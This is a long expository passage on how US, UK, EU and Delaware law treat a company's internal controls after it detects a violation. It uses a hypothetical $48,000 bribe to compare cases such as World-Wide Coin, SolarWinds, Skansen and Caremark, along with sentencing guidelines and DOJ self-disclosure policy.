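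Audit firms sell SOC 2 reports, so they have a reason to reassure clients about exceptions, but an auditor can still modify the opinion. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Can You Fail a SOC 2 Examination* gives four grounds for doing so: management has described the system unfairly, the controls would not meet their objectives even if they worked as described, the controls did not work effectively throughout the period, or the auditor could not get enough evidence.

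Illinois state agencies share a hosting service that has had most of these problems. For the year to June 2021, the Illinois Office of the Auditor General modified its SOC 2 opinion because controls had not operated effectively. The next year, the office found three material weaknesses: the description of the system was inaccurate, some controls were unsuitably designed, and some had again not operated effectively. For the year to June 2023, it gave an adverse opinion, citing all three problems. By the year to June 2025, the opinion had improved to a qualified one, though the office still wanted better control over access to the service's systems and premises.

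An auditor finds these exceptions, just as the pump company's auditor found the duplicate sale. But an exception is a lapse in one control, not an error that got past all of them. Customers can also judge the lapses, because the report lists them even when the opinion is clean. Under AS 2201, by contrast, the auditor tells only the company about deficiencies less severe than a material weakness.

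### Whether one improper payment shows inadequate controls

American law makes weak controls an offence in themselves. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA), best known for forbidding bribes to foreign officials, also requires public companies to keep accurate books and maintain a system of internal accounting controls. The system must give reasonable assurance that, among other things, employees carry out transactions as management authorised. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, can sue companies that break these rules.

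If the pump company is listed in the United States, the bribe may mean that it also broke the controls rule. On a strict reading it did, because an employee paid a bribe that management had not authorised, so the controls did not provide the assurance they should have. On that reading, a company could not defend itself by showing that its controls were good or that it had found the bribe itself. The opposing reading is that reasonable assurance allows for some improper payments, so the SEC has to show what was wrong with the system.

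Each side can find some support in the first case under these provisions to go through a full trial. In 1979 Joseph Hale took over World-Wide Coin, a rare-coin dealer in Atlanta, and dismissed its chief financial officer. That November the company's auditors warned him by letter of material weaknesses. For example, one employee recorded receipts and payments, issued cheques, made bank deposits and reconciled the bank statements. Hale ignored the letter, and the company replaced the auditors. Employees had access to signed blank cheques, and the company could not adequately document more than $1.7 million in cheques made out to Hale, his affiliates or cash. Within about two years its assets fell from over $2 million to under $500,000, and its staff from over 40 to three.

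In *SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments, Ltd* (1983), Judge Vining ruled for the SEC. He held that the controls provision has no minimum dollar amount and that the SEC did not need to prove intent, both of which support the strict reading. A $48,000 bribe is therefore not too small to count under the FCPA, though it might be too small for an auditor applying AS 2201. But he also held that Congress did not demand a "fail-safe" system at any cost, and that a company may weigh the cost of a control against its benefit. He wrote that "individually, the acts of these defendants do not appear so egregious" as to justify complete liability, and relied on their combined effect.

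The ruling fits the strict reading less well than it fits the view that one payment is not enough, but it cannot settle the matter because World-Wide had almost no controls to defend. Vining complained that the statute has no specific standards for judging whether controls are sufficient, and he wanted courts to limit their rulings to the facts of each case.

His point about ignored warnings is more useful for self-detected violations. He thought a cost-benefit defence would probably fail if managers had chosen not to strengthen controls despite auditors' warnings and the controls then proved disastrous. By extension, the pump company's managers have also been warned once its accountant finds the first bribe. They can argue that demanding proof of work from every consultant seemed too expensive before that bribe, but the argument is much weaker after a second one.

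A more recent case concerned mistakes inside a system that was otherwise in place. In the Sunburst attack, which came to light in 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. The SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, arguing among other things that poor cybersecurity broke the rule on internal accounting controls. No federal court had yet considered whether that rule reached beyond financial accounting, according to Debevoise's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024).

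The SEC had already used the theory that accounting controls requirements cover cybersecurity in settlements. Steptoe & Johnson PLLC's *New York Federal Court Refuses to Extend Accounting Controls Requirements to Cybersecurity* describes one from June 2024 with R.R. Donnelley, a business communications company, over its controls for reporting security incidents to management and protecting its assets from attack. But a settlement does not test the theory in court. On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected it, so the hackers' access to SolarWinds's software did not by itself make the company's accounting controls inadequate.

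He also dismissed a claim about disclosure controls, the procedures that bring important information to the people who write a company's public reports. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds staff had rated some security incidents lower than the company's response plan called for, so senior executives did not hear of them. Engelmayer found that such mistakes in applying a plan did not by themselves show that the system was deficient. This nearly answers the strict reading, since it separates an error within a system from a defect of the system. However, the claim concerned a different rule, and a court would have to extend the reasoning to apply it to a bribe.

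According to the National Law Review's *Judge Dismisses Most SEC Case Against SolarWinds and Its CISO*, the SEC could continue with fraud claims over the security practices that SolarWinds had described on its website. The judge dismissed the claims about what the company disclosed after the attack, partly because they relied on hindsight.

In July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. Instead, on 20 November 2025 they filed a joint agreement to dismiss the case with prejudice, so the SEC cannot sue again over the same conduct. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's "discretion" and says that it does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement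 does not explain what had changed since July. No appeal court reviewed Engelmayer's ruling, and the SEC did not concede that he was right.

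## How US prosecutors and judges credit a violation the company caught

American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit on its behalf, so a court could convict the pump company of bribery no matter how good its controls were. The controls matter when a prosecutor decides whether to charge the company, and if a judge sets its fine. Prosecutors also use the judges' rules on fines to calculate the penalties they negotiate.

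### What judges count as an effective programme

The guidelines for sentencing organisations are in Chapter Eight of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), which federal judges must consult but need not follow. Under §8B2.1, a compliance and ethics programme counts as effective only if it is "generally effective in preventing and detecting criminal conduct", but a failure to prevent or detect the offence in question "does not necessarily mean" that the programme is ineffective.

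Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, a compliance programme's failure to prevent or detect the offence does not "necessarily" mean that the programme is generally ineffective. Judges assess programmes under this rule only when sentencing a company, so every programme they see has failed to prevent at least one crime. If one failure disqualified a company, none could get credit. But "necessarily" still allows a judge to treat the failure as evidence against the programme. The rule covers programmes that missed the crime as well as those that found it, so a company can get credit without having caught the violation.

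To qualify, a company needs standards and procedures against crime, a board that understands the programme, senior people responsible for it, training, monitoring and auditing, a way for staff to report suspicions without fear of retaliation, and consistent discipline. A small firm can meet these requirements informally, for example by training people in staff meetings. After detecting a crime, a company must also take reasonable steps to remedy the harm and prevent further crimes, including any necessary changes to the programme.

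The Commission adds that a recurrence of similar misconduct "creates doubt" about whether the company took reasonable steps, so a second bribe through the same approval step would count against the pump company.

### What the credit is worth

The judge begins with a base fine, which is the largest of the company's gain from the crime, the loss it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly caused, and a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offence. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5 points for every organisation and rises for factors such as managers' involvement, a record of similar offences or obstruction of justice.

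The judge subtracts 3 points from the company's culpability score if the crime occurred even though the company had an effective compliance programme. She subtracts 5 if the company reported the crime promptly, before any imminent threat of disclosure or investigation, and then cooperated fully and accepted responsibility. She subtracts 2 if the company cooperated and accepted responsibility but did not report the crime, and 1 if it only accepted responsibility.

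The score determines two multipliers. Multiplying the base fine by each gives the lowest and highest fines in the recommended range. The multipliers are 1.00 and 2.00 for a score of 5, 0.40 and 0.80 for a score of 2, and 0.05 and 0.20 for a score of 0 or less. The table uses a base fine of $10 million. Its last two columns are for a company with at least 50 employees whose sales manager took part in the crime, which adds 2 points to the score.

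| What earns the company credit | Score, no manager involved | Fine range | Score, sales manager involved | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | $10m–$20m | 7 | $14m–$28m |
| An effective programme | 2 | $4m–$8m | 4 | $8m–$16m |
| Prompt report, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | $0.5m–$2m | 2 | $4m–$8m |
| Both | −3 | $0.5m–$2m | −1 | $0.5m–$2m |

Reporting a violation reduces the fine more than having an effective compliance programme does. If no manager took part, reporting reduces the minimum fine by 95%, and an effective programme reduces it by 60%. If reporting has already brought a company's culpability score to 0, its programme doesn't lower the fine range further, though the judge may consider a score below 0 when choosing a fine within the range.

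A company can also reach a culpability score of 0 without catching the violation. If it had an effective programme that missed a bribe the police later found, it gets 3 points off for the programme and 2 for cooperating and accepting responsibility. It then faces the same fine range as a company that found and reported its own bribe. The difficulty would be persuading the judge that the programme was generally effective.

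These reductions apply only to the fine. The judge also adds any gain from the crime that the company has not paid back in some other way. If the $10 million base was the company's profit from the bribe and it has returned none of it, the total is $20 million to $30 million at a score of 5 and $10.5 million to $12 million at a score of 0. The credit therefore reduces the total by about 50% to 60%.

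The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) will adjust the base-fine table for inflation on 1 November 2026. The base fine for an offence at level 28 will rise from $10 million to $15 million. Judges will still use the current table for crimes committed before that date, and the adjustment does not affect the multipliers.

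### When a manager took part

A company can lose the 3 points for its programme in two ways. One is to delay unreasonably in reporting a crime to the authorities after learning of it. The Commission allows a reasonable time for an internal investigation, so the pump company would probably keep the points if it found the bribe on 14 April, investigated for six weeks and reported it in June. It would probably lose them if its directors waited a year to see whether anybody else noticed.

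A company can also lose the reduction if somebody senior took part in the crime, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission distinguishes two ranks, and the previous edition of its *Guidelines Manual* (2024) defines them with examples. "High-level personnel" include the person in charge of a major unit such as sales, and in a company with 200 or more employees their involvement normally rules out the reduction. "Substantial authority personnel" also include people with less power, such as a sales manager. If one of them took part, the judge presumes that the programme was ineffective, but the company can try to rebut this. The pump company's position therefore depends partly on whether its sales manager runs the department or reports to somebody who does.

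There is an exception to both rules, and it is the only part of the calculation that asks whether the company's own programme found the crime. The company must meet four conditions:

- The people who run the compliance programme report directly to the board or to a board committee.
- The programme detected the crime before anyone outside the organisation did, or before outside discovery was reasonably likely.
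- The company promptly reported the crime to the authorities.
- Nobody who ran the programme took part in the crime, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it.

The pump company seems to meet the second condition, since its accountant found the bribe before the police did. But a prosecutor might object that the monthly review is ordinary bookkeeping, not part of a programme to detect crime. The company may also fail the first condition if its compliance officer reports to the finance director and never speaks to the board. Even if the company meets all four conditions, it only becomes eligible for credit again, and the judge still has to decide whether the programme was effective.

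The PCAOB is stricter, treating fraud by senior managers as a sign of a material weakness even when the company uncovers it. There is a good argument for the Commission's exception. A senior manager can often override controls or pressure the people who run them, so catching one is a harder test of a programme than catching a clerk. The first condition makes the catch more credible, because a compliance officer with access to the board can bypass the manager.

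### Why so few companies receive the reduction

Judges have almost never given the 3-point reduction for having an effective compliance programme. The Sentencing Commission reviewed the first thirty years of these rules and found that 11 of 4,946 organisations had received it, and that 1.5% had received the full 5 points for reporting themselves. The Commission gave the 11 as 0.5% of organisations rather than 0.2%, probably because judges do not apply the fine rules in every case. It also found that 10.4% of organisations had a programme of some kind. If the 0.5% and the 10.4% have the same base, judges gave the reduction to about one in twenty of the organisations that had a programme.

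More recent figures are similar. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, courts sentenced 110 organisations in the 2025 fiscal year and between 80 and 113 in each of the four years before. Environmental crimes, to which the fine formula does not apply, made up 37% of the 2025 cases. Judges used the formula for only 36 organisations. Commission data show that 35 of those had no compliance and ethics programme, so at most one could have received the 3 points. None of the 36 received the 5 points for reporting, though 15 cooperated.

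These figures cover only companies that prosecutors charged and courts sentenced, so they do not show that compliance programmes rarely work. When federal prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, they consider how good its programme was "at the time of the offense", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. Many of the better programmes therefore never come before a judge.

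Suppose 200 companies commit the same crime, and 100 of them have good compliance programmes. If prosecutors charge 10 of those 100 and 80 of the others, and every case ends in a conviction, courts will sentence 90 companies, of which 11% have good programmes. Half of all the offenders had a good programme, so an observer who saw only the sentenced companies would greatly underestimate how common good programmes were among offenders.

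The same process may explain why judges reject most of the programmes they see. Companies that had a programme and still faced charges are likely to be those whose programmes looked weak to prosecutors. However, the Commission's rules may be too strict, particularly on managers' involvement, and many convicted organisations may be small firms that never set up a programme. Sentencing data cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would need to know how many companies with good programmes committed crimes and escaped charges, but prosecutors do not publish every decision to drop a case.

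### Morgan Stanley and the cartels

Morgan Stanley is one of the companies missing from the sentencing data. In April 2012 Garth Peterson, a former managing director in the bank's Chinese property business, pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade its internal accounting controls. He had told colleagues that a state-owned company was buying a stake in a Shanghai building, but the buyer was a shell company he controlled with a Chinese official and a lawyer.

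The Justice Department chose not to charge the bank, a decision known as a declination. It said the bank's controls had given reasonable assurance that employees were not bribing officials. The bank had trained Peterson on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act seven times and had reminded him at least 35 times to comply with it.

The department gave credit for training and reminders that had failed to prevent Peterson's bribery. These controls helped show that he knew he was breaking the rules and had to deceive his employer to do it, but they are much weaker evidence of how many other bribes the bank would have caught. The bank had also disclosed the case voluntarily and cooperated with the investigation, so the decision does not show whether its controls would have been enough on their own.

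The department's Antitrust Division, which prosecutes cartels, took the opposite position for many years. Until July 2019, when deciding on charges, it gave companies no credit for a compliance programme that had failed to stop a cartel. This was partly because of its leniency programme, under which the first cartel member to report avoids prosecution. The division reasoned that a company with a good programme would have found the cartel and reported it first, so a company facing charges must have had a poor one.

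This reasoning wrongly treats reporting first as a sign of a better programme. Two members of a cartel might have equally good programmes and find the violation a day apart, but only one can report first. The refusal was also hard to reconcile with §8B2.1, under which failing to prevent or detect a crime does not necessarily make a programme ineffective. In 2019 the division dropped its blanket refusal and began to consider programmes when deciding on charges.

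The sentencing guidelines set a floor for the multipliers in price-fixing and bid-rigging cases, so a company in a cartel cannot reduce its fine range as far as the table above shows, however good its programme.

### A catch as a "strong indicator"

For other crimes, the *Evaluation*, the Justice Department's guide for prosecutors, gives the most direct official answer to whether catching a violation shows that controls worked. If a programme identified misconduct in time for the company to remedy and report it, prosecutors should see this as a "strong indicator that the compliance program was working effectively", as quoted by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an association for compliance professionals. The association adds that misconduct can occur even when a programme is working.

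Whether the indicator really is strong depends on how much weight the prosecutor gives to "in time". For the regulator in the earlier example, one internal detection raised the probability of strong controls only from 50% to 54%. Now suppose that companies with strong controls find the problem early, repair it and report it in 60% of the cases they detect, and companies with weak controls do so in 15%. If she learns that the company did all this, her estimate rises to about 83%:

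(0.323 × 0.6) / (0.323 × 0.6 + 0.271 × 0.15) = 0.83

The 60% and 15% are invented to illustrate how the indicator works. Catching the violation raises the estimate by only four percentage points, and the speed and quality of the response account for the rest of the increase. If companies with weak controls responded just as well, the estimate would stay at 54%.

The gap may be smaller for self-reporting than for the rest of the response. A company may report because its controls found a bribe and its directors wanted to do the right thing, or because the employee who raised the matter has hired a lawyer and the directors expect him to go to the government. The prosecutor gets the same report either way, so she would learn more by asking how the company first heard of the bribe and what its directors knew when they decided to disclose it.

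A prosecutor sees only the violations that the company found and chose to reveal. But unlike most outside observers, she can ask whether the company rechecked other payments through the same consultant, or how its review performed when tested. If the company has no answer, she should give it little credit for the catch alone.

Since its September 2024 edition, the same guide has directed prosecutors to consider how companies manage the risks of new technology, including the misuse of AI, according to the speech announcing that edition, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*.

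### The 2026 policy and who told the department first

On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice announced a single Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for all corporate crimes except antitrust crimes, which fall under the leniency programme. It replaces the separate policies of the department's divisions and local offices. According to *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily disclosed the misconduct to the department, cooperated fully, remedied the problem promptly and properly, and had no aggravating circumstances.

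Aggravating circumstances include very serious or widespread misconduct, severe harm and certain earlier criminal cases. Prosecutors can still decline to charge the company after weighing these against its response. Under the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, a company that receives a declination pays no criminal fine, but it must give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims.

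*New Comprehensive Justice Department Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), by the law firm HeplerBroom, lists five requirements for "voluntary self-disclosure". The company must disclose in good faith to the right part of the department, which must not already know of the misconduct. The company must not have had an earlier duty to tell the department. It must also come forward before an imminent threat of disclosure or investigation, and reasonably promptly after learning of the misconduct.

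None of the five requires the company to have detected the violation itself. Credit depends on who told the Department of Justice first, so the pump company could qualify whether its accountant found the bribe, a rival consultant wrote to its directors, or a prospective buyer found the payment while checking its books. The May 2025 version of the department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, which the new policy replaced, did not require the company to find the misconduct itself either.

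This makes sense given the department's goals for the policy. It said in March that the incentives let it pursue guilty individuals quickly, obtain justice for victims and deter crime. For those purposes, how the company learned of the bribe matters little, as long as the company passes on names and evidence while they are still useful. The credit is closer to a reward for information than to an assessment of the company's controls.

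The whistleblower rule relaxes the requirement that the department must not already know. If an employee reports the bribe to both the company and the department, the company can still qualify for a declination even if the department heard first. Paul, Weiss notes that under the 2026 policy the company must disclose as soon as reasonably practicable and no later than 120 days after it receives the internal report. The earlier version allowed the full 120 days in every case. Companies have a reason to take internal reports seriously, because the deadline starts to run even if the person who receives the report ignores it.

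Some companies disclose in good faith but miss one of the requirements. McDermott's *DOJ further incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy* (2026) describes this as a "near miss", which can happen because the Justice Department already knew about the misconduct, the company had a prior duty to disclose it, or the company waited too long. If the company met every other requirement, prosecutors will normally offer it a non-prosecution agreement, under which they bring no charges as long as the company keeps to the terms. The agreement lasts less than three years and does not require an outside monitor. The company pays a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the sentencing guidelines range.

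A company with a $10 million base fine and a culpability score of 5 would have its score reduced to 3 for cooperating and accepting responsibility. The minimum multiplier for a score of 3 is 0.60, so the fine range would start at $6 million. A discount of 50% to 75% off that amount would leave a fine of $1.5 million to $3 million. The May 2025 policy fixed the discount at 75%, which would have made the fine $1.5 million.

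A near miss can result from something the company could not have known. Suppose the police in the official's country told American prosecutors about the bribe on 10 April, and the accountant found it four days later. The company investigates and reports it in June, unaware that the department already has a file. Its review worked as well as it would have if the police had reported the bribe later, but the company may now pay a fine and sign an agreement when it could have received a declination.

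The quality of a company's controls still affects the outcome. A company cannot disclose a bribe it does not know about, and the longer it takes to learn of one, the more time outsiders have to discover it first. Bribery that continues undetected for years is also more likely to become widespread enough to count as an aggravating circumstance.

Controls matter most when prosecutors judge the remedy. The company must analyse and correct the root causes of the misconduct, discipline those responsible, including supervisors who failed in their oversight, and put an effective compliance programme in place. Prosecutors may also look at whether the company tests the programme. If the pump company had left its approval step unchanged, it could not satisfy them by pointing out that its accountant caught the violation.

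*DOJ Issues First Resolution Under Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, a law firm's alert, reports that the first case under the new policy ended in a declination for a company called Balt. The case involved foreign bribery, which the older policy already covered, so it shows little about how prosecutors will treat other crimes. Andrews, Lew and colleagues (2026) conclude that even with the clearer rewards, whether to disclose remains a complex judgment that depends on the facts.

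The policy requires a company to report misconduct promptly after becoming aware of it, so it measures the delay in reporting rather than the time taken to detect the misconduct. Suppose one company finds a bribe within six weeks but does not report it for a year, while another takes six years to find a similar bribe and reports it the following week. If the department has not already heard of either bribe, the second company can still qualify for a declination, but the first probably cannot, even though it had the better review.

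## Legal tests that look at prevention or at the response instead

In the United States, good controls can reduce a company's punishment but do not affect whether it is guilty, whereas in Britain they can be a defence. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits a crime if somebody who works for it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win it business. According to the government's *Bribery Act 2010 guidance*, the company has a defence if it can prove that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such bribery. The offence also covers foreign companies that do part of their business in the UK, so the pump company could be prosecuted if it sold pumps from an office in London.

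Parliament later created a similar offence of failing to prevent fraud, which has been in force since September 2025. According to the Home Office's official guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), the offence applies only to large organisations, defined as those that meet at least two of three criteria: more than 250 employees, £36 million in turnover and £18 million in assets. The fraudster must have intended to benefit the organisation or its clients, though this need not be the main motive. A salesman who misleads customers to raise his own commission also raises his employer's sales, so the employer can be liable even if no director knew.

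A company accused of failing to prevent fraud can defend itself by proving that it had "reasonable" procedures, or that nobody could reasonably have expected it to have any. It only has to show that this is more likely than not. A judge might read "reasonable" as more forgiving than "adequate", but both defences raise the same problem.

### How procedures can be adequate when somebody paid a bribe

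A company needs the adequate procedures defence only after somebody has paid a bribe, so, like the American sentencing credit, the defence would be useless if a single failure ruled it out. The Ministry of Justice's 2011 guidance, *The Bribery Act 2010*, accepts that no procedures can prevent all bribery, and that the Act is not meant to bring the full force of the criminal law against a well-run company over an isolated incident. Procedures should be in proportion to the company's risks, size and complexity. Their adequacy therefore depends on what the company had in place beforehand, much as an American auditor grades a control by what it could miss, whatever it has actually missed.

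The ministry also expects courts to focus on the procedures meant to stop the particular person who paid the bribe, which makes the defence harder than it first appears. If the pump company's sales manager paid the bribe, the company could not rely on good training for its engineers. It would have to defend the approval step, which had failed at least once.

It could still succeed if the approval step were good. Suppose the supervisor had checked the consultant's references and asked for the market research, and the sales manager had given him a convincing forgery. A jury might well accept that the procedure was adequate. The jury would probably be less sympathetic if the supervisor had only matched the invoice to a purchase order. In one of the ministry's illustrative case studies, the sales staff of a small installation firm hire consultants to help it win tenders. The ministry suggests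 that the firm check consultants before hiring them, define their pay in detail and give staff a confidential way to report suspicions.

Detective controls have a secondary role. The ministry says that systems for detecting bribery help a company learn how well its prevention works, and the Home Office treats fraud detection as one element of monitoring, so the monthly review counts towards the pump company's procedures. Catching the bribe on 14 April counts for little, however, because the Home Office says a company must have had its procedures in place when the fraud was committed, and the bribery defence seems to work the same way. If the review had found a bribe two years earlier and the company had tightened its approval step in response, that change would help its defence over the March bribe.

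### R v Skansen Interiors

Skansen Interiors, the first company to argue this defence before a jury, had caught the bribery itself. It refurbished offices, mainly in London, and had about 30 staff working in one room. In 2013 it won two contracts worth £6 million. Its managing director, Stephen Banks, paid £10,000 in two instalments to Graham Deakin, a project manager at the property firm that had run the tender, with a further £29,000 to follow.

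*The jury is out on compliance in the first test*, by CMS, the law firm that defended Skansen, describes how the managers hid the payments. A company set up for Deakin or his son sent invoices for surveys, drawings and consultancy that it never provided, and senior managers approved them. When somebody questioned why the invoices were charged to the two projects, the managers told the accounts team to move them to an unrelated code for overseas subsistence. Skansen's financial controls had therefore produced a warning, but the managers it should have exposed dealt with it themselves.

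Ian Pigden-Bennett took over as chief executive in January 2014. Banks told him about the arrangement, described it as payment for genuine work, and said £29,000 was still due. Pigden-Bennett was not convinced and began an investigation. The company had no specific anti-bribery policy, so he wrote one and had all staff agree to it by email. Banks agreed, and a few days later he tried to put through the £29,000. The company stopped the payment, dismissed Banks and its commercial director, and reported the matter to the National Crime Agency and the police. It later gave the police confidential reports and legal advice that it could have withheld.

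The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, charged Skansen in March 2017, when the company had been dormant for almost three years and had no assets. According to MLex's *Skansen was charged with bribery in UK despite self-reporting, former CEO says* (2018), the CPS had considered a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a charge while a company keeps to agreed terms, but dropped the idea because Skansen could not pay a fine. Prosecutors justified the trial as a message to the industry.

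Skansen argued that a small, local firm did not need elaborate controls. It cited its general policies on honesty, one of which was posted on the office wall, its several levels of invoice approval, and the clauses against bribery in its contracts. It also argued that stopping the largest payment showed that its procedures worked. The prosecution replied that there was no evidence of training, that nobody had been responsible for preventing bribery, and that the company had not responded to the new Act. According to Hogan Lovells' *Delusions of adequacy* (2018), the prosecution also treated the new policy as a sign that the old ones had been inadequate.

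In February 2018, after a two-day trial, the jury found Skansen guilty. Judge Taylor gave it an absolute discharge, which means a conviction without punishment, but said she would have imposed a substantial fine if the company had had any money. Banks and Deakin had already pleaded guilty, and that April she sentenced Banks to 12 months in prison and Deakin to 20.

### What one jury's verdict can show

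Skansen's argument about the £29,000 was weak because stopping the payment did not undo the offence. The Bribery Act makes it a crime to offer or promise a bribe as well as to pay one, and by then Deakin already had £10,000 and Skansen had the contracts. The catch was also weak evidence about the controls of 2013. Pigden-Bennett stopped the payment in 2014 because he did not believe the explanation he was given. If the company had kept its old chief executive, the third invoice might have been paid like the first two.

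The prosecution's argument about the new policy is also inconclusive. A company can improve procedures that were already adequate, and the Ministry of Justice suggests that companies review their procedures after a bribery incident. If juries routinely treated improvements as an admission that the earlier procedures were inadequate, companies would have a reason to delay making them.

Nobody knows which of these arguments persuaded the jurors, because English juries do not give reasons, and the judge did not say what adequate procedures would have been. The burden of proof was on Skansen, so the verdict means only that the jurors were not satisfied that its procedures were adequate. They may have thought the invoice controls too weak, or wanted a specific policy, or found it hard to accept any defence from a company whose managing director had paid the bribes. CMS concludes that general policies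 and normal accounting controls will not protect even the smallest company. This is a reasonable warning to clients, but an unexplained verdict cannot establish it.

The verdict doesn't bind later juries. Freshfields' *Section 7 adequate procedures defence finally put to the test* calls the prosecution an unusual choice for a test case, and Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, question whether it is a precedent for anything. The following year, a House of Lords committee asked the government to clarify "adequate procedures", but it declined (Ashfords, *Anti-bribery Procedures*, 2019).

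The case does show that a company can find a bribe, stop a payment, dismiss those responsible, report itself and still be convicted. Pigden-Bennett told MLex that the police would never have known if the company had not reported itself, and that no procedures would have stopped "rogue directors" like these. Even if he is right, this helps Skansen less than he seems to think. A jury could conclude that no procedure was missing, but it could equally conclude that a company that needs protection from its own directors should have given its accounts staff someone else to tell. Skansen had no documented way for staff to report concerns about senior managers.

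A company in Skansen's position might avoid trial now. Mondaq's *The SFO Publishes Its 2025-26 Annual Report* describes a 2025 policy of the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes the largest cases. Under it, companies that report themselves and cooperate fully can expect an invitation to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement unless there are exceptional circumstances. Mondaq's *Major Law Reforms And Shifting SFO Guidance Impacts Corporate Criminal Enforcement* reports that guidance shared by the SFO and the CPS now encourages prosecutors to consider a company's defence before charging it and to check early whether it could pay a fine. These changes reward the company's response, as American declinations do, but they leave the defence as it was in 2018. A company that goes to trial still has to prove that its earlier procedures were adequate.

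### No discount on European cartel fines

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition rules, does not reduce a company's cartel fine for having a compliance programme. It encourages such programmes and does not increase the fine when one fails. In its view, a programme's purpose is to keep the company within the law, so the proper reward is having no fine to pay. If the company has joined a cartel, its programme did not achieve that purpose.

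The Commission also notes that a programme can pay for itself through leniency. The first cartel member to come forward with enough evidence can escape the fine entirely, and later ones can get reductions. A programme that finds a cartel quickly gives the company a better chance of being first.

Early detection also reduces the fine, because the Commission bases it partly on how long the company took part in the cartel. Under its 2006 guidelines, the Commission multiplies a share of the company's yearly sales of the product by the number of years the company took part, and normally adds a one-off amount of 15% to 25% of yearly sales. If those sales are €20 million and the Commission uses 15% for both parts, the basic fine is €6 million for one year (€3 million + €3 million) and €21 million for six years (€18 million + €3 million). A company whose review ends the cartel after one year instead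 of six therefore saves €15 million, even without a discount for its programme.

Competition lawyers and business groups object that this policy treats every failure as a total failure. Leniency does not fully answer their objection, because in Europe, as in America, only one company can be the first to report. The American Antitrust Division dropped a similar policy in 2019, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can reduce a fine by up to 10% for genuine efforts to comply.

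The critics have a better case on fairness than on incentives. A 10% discount on the €21 million fine would be worth €2.1 million, far less than the €15 million saved by finding the cartel five years earlier. But a company that took compliance seriously and was deceived for six years by a determined employee pays the same as one that never tried to comply. The Commission can reply that judging which programmes were serious would be slow and would encourage companies to buy programmes for show.

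### What Delaware expects of directors

A separate question in American company law is whether the directors themselves failed. Delaware's courts have largely shaped the law on this question because many large American companies are incorporated there. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf and make them repay the company for losses they caused by breaching their duties.

The modern rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for informing them about compliance. He thought only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make them liable. He was approving a settlement, so he did not have to apply this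 standard to a contested verdict.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors are liable if they completely failed to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to oversee it. Both grounds require that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. AmSouth had a reporting system, and the court upheld the dismissal of the suit, warning against treating a bad outcome as proof of bad faith. The warning guards against the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in their students.

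Although the rule is hard on shareholders, the same court allowed a suit to proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. According to the complaint, managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about it. The managers' efforts to meet food regulations did not defeat the claim, because the duty concerned the board. The court decided only that the complaint was strong enough to proceed, not that the directors were liable.

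Lawyers call a warning of this kind a red flag, meaning a sign of wrongdoing that a director could ignore only in bad faith. A detected violation that reaches the board is a red flag. It helps the directors by showing that information reaches them, but it also means they can no longer claim they did not know. A court will then look at how they responded.

McDonald's shareholders alleged that the company's leaders had ignored sexual harassment, and Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled on their claims twice in 2023. In January he held that officers, the senior managers who run a company from day to day, have a duty of oversight as directors do, and he let the claim against the former head of human resources go ahead. In March he dismissed the claim against the directors. He accepted that the complaint described red flags that had reached them, but he could not infer bad faith because they had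 responded with measures such as new policies, new training and the hiring of consultants.

The directors did not have to show that these measures worked. Directors are liable only for bad faith, so an honest but clumsy response will usually protect them. Dismissal of such a suit is weak evidence that the company's controls were good, because a board with mediocre controls would normally win too.

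### The same bribe under each test

The bribe would fall under the British and Delaware rules if the pump company did business in London and was incorporated in Delaware. The European rule concerns cartels, so it would apply if the sales manager had instead paid the $48,000 to a rival for staying out of a European tender.

| What happened | British defence | European cartel fine | Delaware directors |
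|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor only matched paperwork; the accountant found the payment in six weeks, and the board acted | Probably fails | No discount for the programme, but a short cartel and a chance of leniency | Not liable |
| The same, but the board heard of the payment and deliberately did nothing | Probably fails, and is weaker still for any later bribe | Grows for as long as the cartel lasts | May be liable |
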